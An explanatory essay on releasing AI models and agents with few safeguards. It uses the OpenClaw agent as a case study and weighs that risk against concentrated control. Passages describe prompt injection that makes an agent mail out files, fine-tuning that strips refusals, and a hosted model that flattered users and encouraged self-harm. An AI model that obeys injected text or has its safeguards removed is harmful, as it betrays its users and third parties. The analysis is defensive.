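# Releasing capable AI with minimal safeguards: what it shows about developers, and how the risk compares with concentrated control

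## What counts as a release, a safeguard and concentrated control

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it act by reading files, sending messages or running commands on a computer. Companies and volunteer projects publish agents and the models behind them for anyone to use, but vary widely in how much protection they build in first. Critics conclude that developers who release powerful systems with little more than a warning do not take safety seriously. Defenders answer that it would be worse if only a few companies or governments had the strongest AI.

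OpenClaw, for example, is a free, open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer or in the cloud, and people use it to organise their inboxes and calendars (SiliconANGLE, *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates*, 2026). It can also execute any command on the machine where it runs. OpenClaw's maintainers say in their security guide that no setup is "perfectly secure". By default, the program runs commands without asking for approval, and users have to turn on the protection that isolates it from the rest of the machine.

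Whether it is reckless to release capable AI with minimal safeguards depends on what the developer released, which protections still work once the user has it, and what sort of concentrated control the release is supposed to counter. People who debate the issue tend to confuse these questions with one another.

### Agent software, open weights and hosted models

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training and which turn an input into an output. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud company, and users reach it through an app or through an API, which lets other people's programs connect to it. Agent software gives a model tools, memory and permission to act. OpenClaw's code is open, but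 the model it calls may be a hosted one from OpenAI or Anthropic, or a downloaded one on the user's own hardware. The phrase "open-source agent" therefore describes the agent software, but not necessarily the model.

Most open-weight models are not open source, although people often call them that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risk, notes that developers usually withhold the training code and data, and that some attach restrictive licences. It sets out seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to weights, code and data that anyone may use without restriction.

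A developer can also move a single model along this scale over time. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI broadened access and offered an API, and it published the weights last, after its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is a company's account of its own conduct. The example still shows that choosing between an open and a closed release often means deciding when to publish the weights.

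For risk, the important thing is who keeps a hand on the system after release.

| | Who can see misuse | Who can patch the system | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open agent software | The user; also the model's host, if the agent calls a hosted model | The maintainers write a fix, and each user has to install it | Nobody can recall the copies; a model's host can cut off an account |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone, but only for their own copy | Nobody; download sites can make copies harder to find |
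| Hosted model | The host | The host, for all users at once | The host, or a government that gives the host an order |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published the model's weights that August, and people now download them more than 3 million times a month from the platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face could delete its copy, which would stop many casual users, but anyone who already has the weights can keep them and pass them on.

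A company that hosts a model can monitor its use and intervene, but may not do so well. Tse and colleagues concede that hosts see only part of what customers do with a model, and that customers can sometimes override its refusals through the retraining services that some hosts offer. Theft of a hosted model's weights could also turn it into something like an open model, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of stolen weights up to December 2025.

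Whether anyone can oversee the use of open agent software after its release depends on the model it runs on. The maintainers cannot watch what private copies do. If the agent calls a hosted model, the host receives every request the agent makes and can close the account, so the host's controls apply to a program that someone else released. If the agent runs on downloaded weights, no one receives its requests or can cut off its access to the model.

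### Which safeguards survive a download

A safeguard is anything that limits what an AI system will do or can reach. Developers can put safeguards in the model's weights, on the server that hosts the model, or in the software on the user's machine. Where a safeguard is placed largely determines what happens to it after someone downloads the model.

Developers train a model on human ratings and examples of attacks until it refuses harmful requests. The weights store the results of this training, so a downloaded copy also refuses at first. But anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, meaning continue its training on new examples, and Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo safety training. An attacker doesn't need to collect these examples, because the model itself will write them with the right prompt. Fine-tuning on harmless data can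 also weaken refusals without the user intending or noticing it.

Not every misuser needs these skills, because one competent person can disable a model's safeguards and others can download the result. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned for this purpose.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer than defences added after training, because nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is ten times as effective as those defences at resisting harmful fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole scientific domains but much less well for general tendencies such as toxicity, and it is unclear whether it can help where the harmful skill is nearly the same as the useful one, as in computer security. A user can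 also supply the missing information through a search tool. Attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge have done badly, because researchers broke leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

Service-side safeguards are the filters, monitors and account checks that a host runs. Separate filters screen the user's input and the model's output, a monitor looks for patterns of abuse across an account, and the host can ban the customer. None of these safeguards is built into the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, which helps honest businesses deploy it safely, but anyone else can leave it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore treats misuse of open weights as a shared international problem, since the risk crosses borders and no one can recall the weights once they are released.

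Permissions and isolation matter most for agents, since an agent does harm through its actions. Permissions determine which files, accounts and commands the agent may use, and whether it has to ask first. Isolation, or sandboxing, confines it to a sealed-off part of the machine. These safeguards remain after a download because they are part of the program. The user can turn them off, but most users keep the default settings. A product is secure by default if its protections are on at installation and the user must act to turn them off.

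TechSpot reported that OpenClaw 2.0 still left isolation off by default, though it added other protections, such as hiding passwords from the model. By contrast, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that an automated check would, by default, review its coding agent's actions and block risky ones in new sessions on most of its paid plans. The check replaces a person's approval of each action, which counts against Anthropic in this comparison, but it gives users some protection even if they don't change any settings.

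Agents need these limits because of prompt injection, an attack that plants text in a page, message or file so that an agent mistakes it for its user's instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their mail, and one message tells the agent to send a folder of documents to an outside address. The model receives both the user's request and the attacker's instruction as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the two. If the agent has permission to read the folder and send mail, it may send the documents.

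The attacker only needs a way to get text in front of the agent, not access to the agent itself. OpenClaw's maintainers say the problem "is not solved". They describe the standing instructions that a developer gives a model as soft guidance, and say that hard enforcement comes from permissions, approvals and isolation. Companies with large safety budgets have not solved the problem either. Developers' defences improved during 2025, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

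### Why a warning is not a safeguard

A warning can work only by changing what its reader decides to do, since it leaves the system's abilities unchanged. Someone who wants to cause harm or misjudges the danger will ignore it. A careful reader may respond by isolating the agent on a spare computer, but then the safeguard is the isolation, which the user supplied.

Licence terms have much the same weakness. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade. A developer can still sue over a breach of its licence, but only if it can find the user and a court that will hear the case.

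A developer can reasonably argue that users who accept an honestly explained danger take on the risk themselves, as long as the damage stays on their own machines. OpenClaw's maintainers defend command execution without approval as a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator. But an agent with a mail account and a network connection can also harm people who never saw or accepted the warning, including those whose messages are in the mailbox and anyone who receives what a hijacked agent sends.

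Warnings and documentation are useful because a business that builds on someone else's model needs to know the model's weaknesses to guard against them. But a developer who offers a warning in place of safeguards leaves the work of adding them to the user, with no assurance that anyone will do it.

### Three forms of concentrated control

Concentration risk is the danger that a few companies, people or governments will control the strongest AI and misuse it, withhold it or become a single point of failure. Defenders of open release often cite this risk, usually without saying which of these three dangers they mean.

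The mildest form of concentrated control is market dependence, in which businesses and public services rely on a handful of suppliers who can raise prices, change terms or have an outage that affects all their customers at once. In a post written after the White House's October 2023 order on AI, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that open weights help because the original developer no longer controls how others use the model. But only a few companies can afford to train large models, and smaller firms that build on those companies' releases may entrench them. Open models can also be a single point of failure. Tse and colleagues warn that if a few open models underlie a large share of applications, one flaw spreads to all of them.

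A more serious possibility is that a company, or a faction inside a company or government, uses AI to seize power. People who try to take over a state have always needed many others to carry out their orders, and any of them could refuse, stall or reveal the plan. Future AI systems might be able to do that work, which would remove this check. It is hard to say how much open weights would help prevent this. They would give rivals a comparable model, but a faction with far more computing power could run far more copies of it.

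State control of access means that a government decides who may use a model. It can do this without owning the model by acting through the host, as when a government order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline. Open weights protect fairly directly against this, because an order to the developer does not affect copies that people already have.

A release that reduces one of these dangers may do nothing about the others. OpenClaw lets users switch models without switching agents, which makes them less dependent on any one supplier. But a user who runs it on a hosted model is still subject to that host and to any government that can give the host orders.

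### Openness and protection are separate variables

Much of the argument treats "open" as if it meant "unprotected" and "hosted" as if it meant "safe". Actual releases fill all four combinations.

| | Guarded | Thinly guarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | gpt-oss: protections built in during training, and misuse tests before release | OpenClaw in its default settings |
| **Hosted** | Claude Code's hosted model, with an automated check on the agent's actions | Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which users had produce sexualised images of real people |

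The two variables do affect each other. Open weights rule out service-side safeguards, so the best-guarded open model has fewer protections than the best-guarded hosted one, and anyone who downloads a guarded model can remove the safeguards from their copy and share it. With a hosted model, the host decides how much protection stays in place. But the developer chooses which safeguards a system is released with, and for agent software, openness puts almost no limit on that choice. OpenClaw's maintainers, for example, could turn isolation on by default and keep all the code open. A critic of OpenClaw's defaults and a defender of its open code may therefore both be right, because they are judging different variables.

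## Release norms, and what breaking them shows about a developer

OpenClaw's maintainers published their code with a warning, following the long-standing custom in free software of leaving precautions to the user. But they left isolation off by default, which broke the long-standing custom among makers of cars and medical devices of testing first and shipping products with their protections on. A critic who takes the release as a sign of carelessness has to show that this second custom applied to OpenClaw, and that a careful developer in the same position would have followed it.

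### "As is" and "tested first"

Free software is software whose code anyone may read, change and pass on, and its licences almost always disclaim liability. The MIT licence, one of the most common, supplies a program "as is" and without any warranty. The GNU General Public License puts the whole risk of the program's quality and performance on the user. This bargain is fair on its own terms, because users get the code for free and can inspect and fix it, while authors usually earn nothing from the work and don't know who runs it. Many authors would stop publishing if users could sue them over faults. Release is also part of the testing, because other people find faults that the author missed.

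Safety engineers assume that the maker knows a product's hazards better than the buyer. The maker therefore looks for hazards before the sale and installs protections at the factory. A table saw, for example, comes with its guard attached, though the buyer can remove it. Secure-by-default software follows the same principle.

The two norms could coexist for decades because faulty software, such as a bad text editor, mostly hurt the person who had chosen to install it. One exception was Heartbleed, a flaw in the free encryption library OpenSSL that researchers disclosed in 2014. It let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of web servers. A handful of people maintained the library on very little money, and most of the people whose passwords were exposed had never heard of OpenSSL. With agents, harm to people who didn't choose the software is no longer an exception. Releasing software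 as a way to test it also works much less well for open-weight models, because the developer's fixes don't reach existing copies.

### From GPT-2 to frontier safety frameworks

AI developers at first followed the academic norm of publishing everything. OpenAI departed from it in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Some researchers dismissed the staged release as publicity. GPT-2 is weak by today's standards, but Casper and colleagues still list staged deployment among the technical safeguards for open weights, because a developer that gives partial access first can watch for unexpected uses and change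 its plans before releasing the weights, which it cannot undo.

Norms for documenting models developed alongside staged release. A group of researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document that explains what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. The large companies expanded this into system cards, which also cover tests of whether a model helps with weapons or hacking. In 2023 Anthropic and then OpenAI published what people now call frontier safety frameworks, which commit a developer to test for certain dangerous capabilities and to have certain protections in place before it releases a model that has them. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to write one.

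According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, and some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable alternative.

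There was never much of a common standard for releasing open weights. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic warned that its hosted model Opus 4 might help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. They concede that those benchmarks do not correspond to Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. Their stronger example is Meta, which published the weights of its Llama 4 models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. When a company of that size can skip its own procedure with few consequences, it is difficult to hold a volunteer project to a supposedly settled norm of testing before release.

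### What the law asks

The law already sets some release norms, mostly for the largest models. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the documentation duties but not the other two. This exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models, open or hosted, must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps companies meet these duties, takes account of how hard it is to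 monitor weights after release. Özcan and colleagues note that it instead steers developers of open models towards safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

In the United States, the states have legislated before the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute makes no exception for open weights. The Future of Life Institute lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the other state laws in force or about to take effect.

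These rules largely don't cover agent software. The thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53 depend on training, and a person who builds an agent on someone else's model may not train anything. The AI Act also exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, comes closer. It requires makers of commercial software to supply it with secure default settings and to fix vulnerabilities. As adopted in 2024, its main duties start in December 2027. The Act exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially, and it puts lighter duties on the foundations that support such projects. In effect, EU legislators have written the safety-engineering norm into law for paid products and kept the "as is" norm for volunteers. A project that starts as a hobby and later sells a hosted version could become subject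 to the stricter rules. Until then, its maintainers can leave every protection off without breaking the law, so their compliance is weak evidence of how careful they are.

### Safety culture, and what outsiders can see of it

When critics of a release say that its developer "doesn't take safety seriously", they are making a claim about its safety culture. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced that term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. INSAG's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and the people who work there, which makes sure that safety issues get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". A safety culture is tested when safety conflicts with speed, cost or prestige, because an organisation gives up nothing by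 praising safety at other times.

INSAG's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), in a passage quoted in *Much ado about safety culture* (2006), traced the accident to a deficient safety culture throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, ran and regulated reactors, not only among the people at the controls. Responsibility for an AI agent is similarly spread across the company that trains the model, the maintainers who write the agent and the business that deploys it, and care by one of them does not make up for carelessness by the others.

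Attitudes can't be observed directly, but INSAG said they leave tangible signs, and it drew up questions to look for them, such as whether staff follow a procedure even when there is a quicker way, and whether managers support someone who stops work because of a doubt. INSAG's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (2002) adds a numerical check. Near misses outnumber accidents by at least ten to one, so if a plant's staff report few near misses for each accident, some of them are probably afraid to report them or don't bother.

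Almost all of these questions need an insider to answer them. An outsider can read an AI company's policy, but INSAG expected every organisation to respond to a list of good practices with "But this is what we do already". How the company responds when something goes wrong is more useful evidence than its policy, partly because much of the response happens in public. INSAG's 1991 report named the thoroughness of reviews after an event and the strength of the corrections as important indicators.

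The 2002 report also describes how an organisation's safety typically declines. Good results lead to overconfidence and then complacency, when minor events begin and nobody studies them properly. Denial follows, as more serious events occur and staff treat each one as an isolated case. Management then dismisses outside critics as biased, and finally the problems become obvious to everyone. Outsiders can look for denial and the rejection of criticism in a developer's statements after an incident. But a developer may reject a criticism because it is wrong, and INSAG warned that indicators of safety culture are hard to measure reliably and deserve only limited weight.

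The concept needs some adjustment for software. A nuclear plant has managers, inspectors and a licence it can lose, whereas an open-source project may have three maintainers in different countries and no employees. But those maintainers often argue about defaults and bug reports on a public website, so outsiders can sometimes see more of how they weigh safety against convenience than they could at a large company.

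### Two attempts to measure practice

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence on agents. It covers 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates, that could act with little supervision, did general-purpose work, were available to the public and met a criterion for importance, such as having a developer worth at least $1 billion. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from websites, documentation and published papers, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025, and a second person checked every entry. They did not test the agents. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, and only four companies gave substantive comments.

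The team found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, often without corresponding safety results. Only four had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The rest had at best documents about the underlying model. This is a serious gap, because an agent's tools, memory and permissions create dangers that testing the model alone will not reveal.

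Releasing a capable agent without publishing safety tests is ordinary among well-funded companies in this industry, and it is not limited to open releases. Of the 30 agents in the index, 23 are fully closed products, and OpenClaw is not included. One of the least documented agents is Comet, the browser agent of the search company Perplexity, which carries out a task without further approval once the user has started it. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or third-party test of Comet, although security researchers had found several prompt-injection flaws in it during 2025.

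The label "none found" means that no public information turned up, while "none" means that there was confirmed to be nothing. Most of the gaps are labeled "none found". A company may have run tests without publishing the results, so the figures measure disclosure and give only an upper limit on how many developers skipped testing.

The *AI Safety Index* assesses companies instead of products. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, each in the domains they knew, and chose their own weights for the indicators. Each company's overall grade is an average of its domain scores. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+,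 Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index is weak evidence that open developers are careless, even though four of its five lowest-ranked companies are known for publishing open weights. One indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, and a company that publishes its weights can hardly do well on it. Information sharing is one of the six domains, so disclosure directly determines a sixth of the grade. That domain's indicators include whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, which the institute organised, in favour of prohibiting superintelligence for now. A company can refuse to sign that statement and still test its models well. xAI failed even though its chatbot Grok is a hosted product.

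The institute acknowledges other limits. Companies control what they disclose, which makes it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The institute cannot verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also says that its focus on what it can document may undervalue safety culture. The assessment was more revealing where its researchers could compare a policy with a company's conduct. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, for example, but the institute judged that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. INSAG said most people are good at spotting this kind of mismatch between "fine words and reality."

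### When an act is evidence of a trait

An act is evidence of carelessness only if careless developers do it more often than careful ones, and the higher the ratio between the two rates, the stronger the evidence. Nearly all careless developers publish their code on the same website, but so do nearly all careful ones, so using that website isn't evidence of carelessness.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the reasoning. A developer counts as careless if it usually puts speed, cost or prestige ahead of safety when they conflict. Suppose that 30% of 1,000 developers are careless, and that 60% of careless developers and 20% of careful ones release a capable system without safeguards. Suppose also that every such release leads to a report of harm, which careless developers ignore 50% of the time and careful ones 10% of the time.

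| Invented figures | Careless | Careful | Share careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Released without safeguards | 180 | 140 | 56% |
| Released, then ignored reported harm | 90 | 14 | 87% |
| Released, then acted on reported harm | 90 | 126 | 42% |

Before the release, an observer who knows nothing else about a developer should put the chance of carelessness at 30%. Of the 320 developers who make such a release, 180 are careless, so the chance rises to 56%. The release is evidence of carelessness, but an observer who confidently called the developer careless on that basis would be wrong nearly half the time.

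If the developer then ignores the reported harm, 104 candidates remain, 90 of them careless, and the probability that the developer is careless rises to 87%. If the developer acts on the report, the probability falls to 42%, which is still above the original 30% because half of the careless developers in this example also act on reports. Ignoring the report is stronger evidence of carelessness than the release was, because careless developers are three times as likely as careful ones to release without safeguards but five times as likely to ignore harm.

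The second step assumes that within each group, a developer's response does not depend on whether it released without safeguards. This is a simplification. For example, a careful developer that released on principle might be slower to admit a mistake, and ignoring a complaint would then be weaker evidence of carelessness.

By the same arithmetic, a developer's silence about safety tests is weak evidence of carelessness. If 30% of developers are careless and 25 of 30 publish no internal results, as with the agents in the AI Agent Index, then silence raises the chance that a developer is careless to at most 36% (0.30 divided by 25/30), and only if every careless developer stays silent. Publishing good tests is more informative than not publishing, because so few developers do it. The true share of careless developers might be far higher than 30%. A common practice can also be a bad one, in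 which case the whole industry deserves criticism, but silence still does little to distinguish one developer from another.

### Testing the innocent explanations

Defenders of a developer who released without safeguards usually say that the release was a hobby project, that it was a matter of principle, that there was no money for safety work, or that safety was the job of whoever made the model. Each explanation implies that careful developers in that position do the same quite often. If so, the 20% in the invented example would be too low.

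Even careful hobbyists probably often release without safeguards. Someone who posts a weekend's work for friends has no testers and no reason to expect strangers to install it. If half of all careful hobbyists release without safeguards, the chance that a developer who does so is careless is only 34%, barely above the estimate before the release. This excuse weakens as the project grows. Once many thousands of people run the program, its maintainers know their users are no longer just friends, and a careful maintainer would change the defaults or look for help. Later versions are therefore better evidence of how careful the maintainers are than the first one.

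Lack of money can explain why a developer publishes no expensive safety tests, but not why it leaves cheap protections switched off. A trial that measures whether a model helps people to cause harm needs volunteers, supervision and expert judges, which a small team can't pay for. Switching on a protective setting costs almost nothing, although users may complain that the program has become less convenient. A developer with little money that publishes no such trials but ships with the cheap protections on is behaving as a careful one would.

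Whether a developer acts on principle is harder to judge, because developers have several motives at once. Özcan and colleagues list a commitment to open science and wide access, a belief that public scrutiny finds safety problems better than internal testing does, and the commercial aim of giving one product away to create demand for another. Outsiders can at least check whether a developer behaves as if it believes in scrutiny. A developer who does should publish known weaknesses, make new ones easy to report and fix those that are reported. An appeal to public scrutiny is not very convincing from a developer who has no way to receive reports. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 18 had a bug bounty or some other programme for reporting vulnerabilities.

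People who believe the model's maker is responsible are often sincere, because nobody has settled who is responsible. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls it an open question whether the companies that develop AI systems or the customers who buy them should be responsible for what the systems do. Nearly all the agents in the AI Agent Index run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the platforms where businesses build their own agents commonly leave the guardrails to the customer.

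Even so, the belief is mistaken about where much of the danger lies. A model's maker can train it to refuse a request for malware, but the agent's maintainers decide which folders and accounts the agent can reach by default. The nuclear industry had a similar problem with its suppliers, and INSAG's 1991 report made plant operators responsible for ensuring that the other organisations on which safety depended did their part. A careful maintainer would similarly find out what the model's safeguards cover and what happens when a user swaps in a model that has none. If the documentation answers these questions, the maintainer seems to have thought about which safeguards to leave to the model's maker.

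### Five facts to record

An outsider who wants to judge a release, or compare it with others, needs a record of five facts.

| Fact | What to record | Why it matters for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Form of access | Agent software, open weights or a hosted model, and the order in which the developer opened each | It determines which protections the developer could have supplied |
| Protections on by default | What limits the system if the user changes nothing | Many are cheap, so lack of money rarely excuses their absence |
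| Tests published beforehand | What the tests covered, who ran them, and whether they examined the whole agent or only its model | Publication is rare enough to count in a developer's favour, while silence counts only a little against it |
| Who bears the risk | The user alone, or also people who never agreed to it | A warning can shift risk only to someone who reads and accepts it |
| Response to harm | How quickly the developer acted, and whether it changed the product or only the documentation | Careful and careless developers are likely to differ most here |

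The record should include dates, because defaults change between versions and a test published after an incident shouldn't be counted as one published before it. It should also keep the AI Agent Index's distinction between "none" and "none found". An observer should judge the original release by what the developer could have known at the time. Harm that nobody could have foreseen is a reason to look closely at how the developer responded, but it doesn't make the release careless.

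## OpenClaw: an autonomous agent released with warnings

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had spent 13 years building a software company, published the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as a way to reach an AI assistant through WhatsApp. He called it Warelay, then Clawdis, then Clawdbot. Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, asked him to change the name Clawdbot, a request that It's FOSS's *What is this Clawdbot, Err Moltbot, Everyone's Screaming About?* describes as polite. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later.

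By then the project was famous. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, counted 117,532 stars for it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 January, and by 2 March it had 247,000. A star is a bookmark that a user adds with one click, so these figures measure attention better than use.

On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. He wrote on his website, steipete.me, that he did not want to turn OpenClaw into a company and that a foundation would keep it open and independent. OpenAI already sponsored the project. TechSpot reported that the move to the foundation took until July. Version 2.0 followed on 30 August, with contributions from 933 people.

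### How a message becomes an action

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, runs continuously on the user's machine and passes text and commands between messaging apps, tools and a separate language model. In their announcement of version 2.0, OpenClaw's maintainers give the example of a user whose brother writes to ask which iPad the user bought for their father. The user tells the agent to find the answer and send it to the brother.

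1. The user's message reaches the gateway through an app such as Telegram, and the gateway checks that the sender has permission to use the agent.
2. The gateway sends the message to the model the user has chosen, along with earlier conversation and a description of the available tools. Unless the model runs on the user's own hardware, this text goes to an outside company.
3. The model's output is a request to use a tool, in this case to search the user's email.
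4. The gateway runs the search with the user's login and sends the receipt back to the model.
5. The model's next output is a request to message the brother, and the gateway sends that message from the user's account.

A longer task takes many such rounds. The agent can find and install tools it lacks, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. Users can also add "skills", folders of instructions for particular tasks. Goldman (2026) points out in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* that the agent decides for itself when to use a skill and how to combine it with others, so a small mistake in its permissions can quickly become serious.

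The agent and its owner use the same login, so the mail service has no way to distinguish them. In *State of the Claw*, a talk he gave when the project was five months old, Steinberger attributed the danger to an agent having access to private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. The iPad errand involves all three, since anyone can send mail to the inbox that the agent searches. He argued, correctly, that every powerful agent has this problem, but OpenClaw's maintainers still decide how much a hijacked agent can reach under the default settings.

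### Which protections were on

OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), a guide dated 25 January, describes the protections in place just as the project became famous. The November version may have had fewer. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, described OpenClaw as "initially launched with limited security controls". The later defaults in this table come mostly from *The trust boundary*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation.

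| Protection | January 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The owner must approve unknown senders | On | On |
| The gateway accepts connections only from its own machine | On | On |
| A password or token protects the gateway | The setup wizard creates one, but a user can skip the wizard | The gateway refuses connections from other machines unless a login is in place |
| Commands run in isolation | Only if the user sets it up | Only if the user sets it up |
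| The user approves each command | Available as a setting on a connected Mac | Off |
| An audit looks for unsafe settings | Only when the user runs it | Only when the user runs it |

The enabled protections deal with people who try to give the agent orders directly. A stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves. But pairing does not protect against prompt injection in the emails the agent reads for its owner.

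The maintainers acknowledged this in the January guide. They also described how, on the first day, a tester asked the agent to list the files in its owner's home directory, and it posted the whole list to a group chat. They advised assuming that attackers can manipulate the model and designing the system so that a manipulated model can do only limited damage. They left isolation, the most direct way to limit the damage, to the user.

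They had some reason to. OpenClaw's standard form of isolation needs Docker, a separate program that many home users don't have, and by default it blocks the agent's commands from reaching the network. The project's later security guide also offers a strict configuration that a user can copy in about a minute, but that configuration is safe largely because it forbids commands altogether. These restrictions prevent the agent from doing much of what people install it to do.

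There is also a reasonable case against asking the user to approve every command. In an undated security plan, OpenClaw's maintainers describe prompts arriving faster than anyone can read them, until users switch approval off to get their work done. They are experimenting with a system that asks only when a command doesn't seem to fit the task. But this argument against relying on prompts does not apply to isolation, which limits what a command can do and requires no prompts.

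### The warnings and the audience

Steinberger described OpenClaw as a hobby project that was not meant for non-technical users. One of its maintainers, known as Shadow, wrote on Discord that if you couldn't run a command line, it was "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". When Steinberger joined OpenAI, he was still calling it "my playground project", and he wrote that an agent his mother could use would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely".

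These warnings were honest. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at CSET, told Goldman that the project was trying to keep its users alert, but that most of them probably wouldn't understand the problems it described. He suggested the average user might want to stay away.

Unlike the warnings, the installer made OpenClaw look easy to use. Installing it takes a single line of code, and the blog post *Who is OpenClaw for?* quotes the comment above that line: "Works everywhere. Installs everything. You're welcome." The hard part comes afterwards, when the user has to keep a server program running, adjust its configuration and check skills written by other people before adding them. According to the post, the project was aimed at non-technical users, but the product needed someone comfortable managing servers.

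Other businesses dropped the warning. The founder of the website AI.com advertised a secure version of OpenClaw usable "without any technical skills". Willison (2026), who quoted the advertisement, thought the product looked like vaporware because customers could so far only reserve a name. Steinberger had no control over such claims, because the licence lets anyone build on the code.

Evidence about who installed OpenClaw is patchy. The website It's FOSS reported that large numbers of people were buying Mac minis to run it. A separate computer keeps the agent away from the files on the user's main one, but it doesn't protect any account the user signs the agent into. Small businesses and freelancers used OpenClaw to find customers. In March the Chinese government moved to stop banks and state agencies from running it on office computers, which suggests that it had spread, or might soon spread,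 well beyond hobbyists.

### How the project answered security reports

In February, OpenClaw had no money to pay people who found flaws. Its reporting policy described the project as "a labor of love" and asked researchers to send fixes along with their reports. The project named Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, as its security lead. Krebs on Security (2026) reported his public warning that outsiders could read every credential the agent used if a user left a misconfigured control page open to the internet. OpenClaw's developers probably want to hear about its weaknesses, since they gave this job to someone who publicises them.

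The same policy excluded prompt injection, installations open to the public internet, and any use that the documentation advises against. According to OpenClaw's security guide, the maintainers usually close a report of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a barrier such as a login or a sandbox. This is a sensible way to sort reports, because nobody has a general fix for prompt injection. But a default installation has no sandbox and no approval step. An attacker who hijacks the agent with an email could therefore do a great deal of damage without crossing any barrier that the project recognises, and the maintainers would normally close a report of that attack.

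In his talk, Steinberger counted 1,142 security advisories, about 17 a day, 99 of them marked critical. He said the team had closed 60%, though that may include reports it rejected. Many reports seemed to come from AI tools, and few included a usable fix. A hasty repair could break the product. Companies, Nvidia in particular, lent engineers to help.

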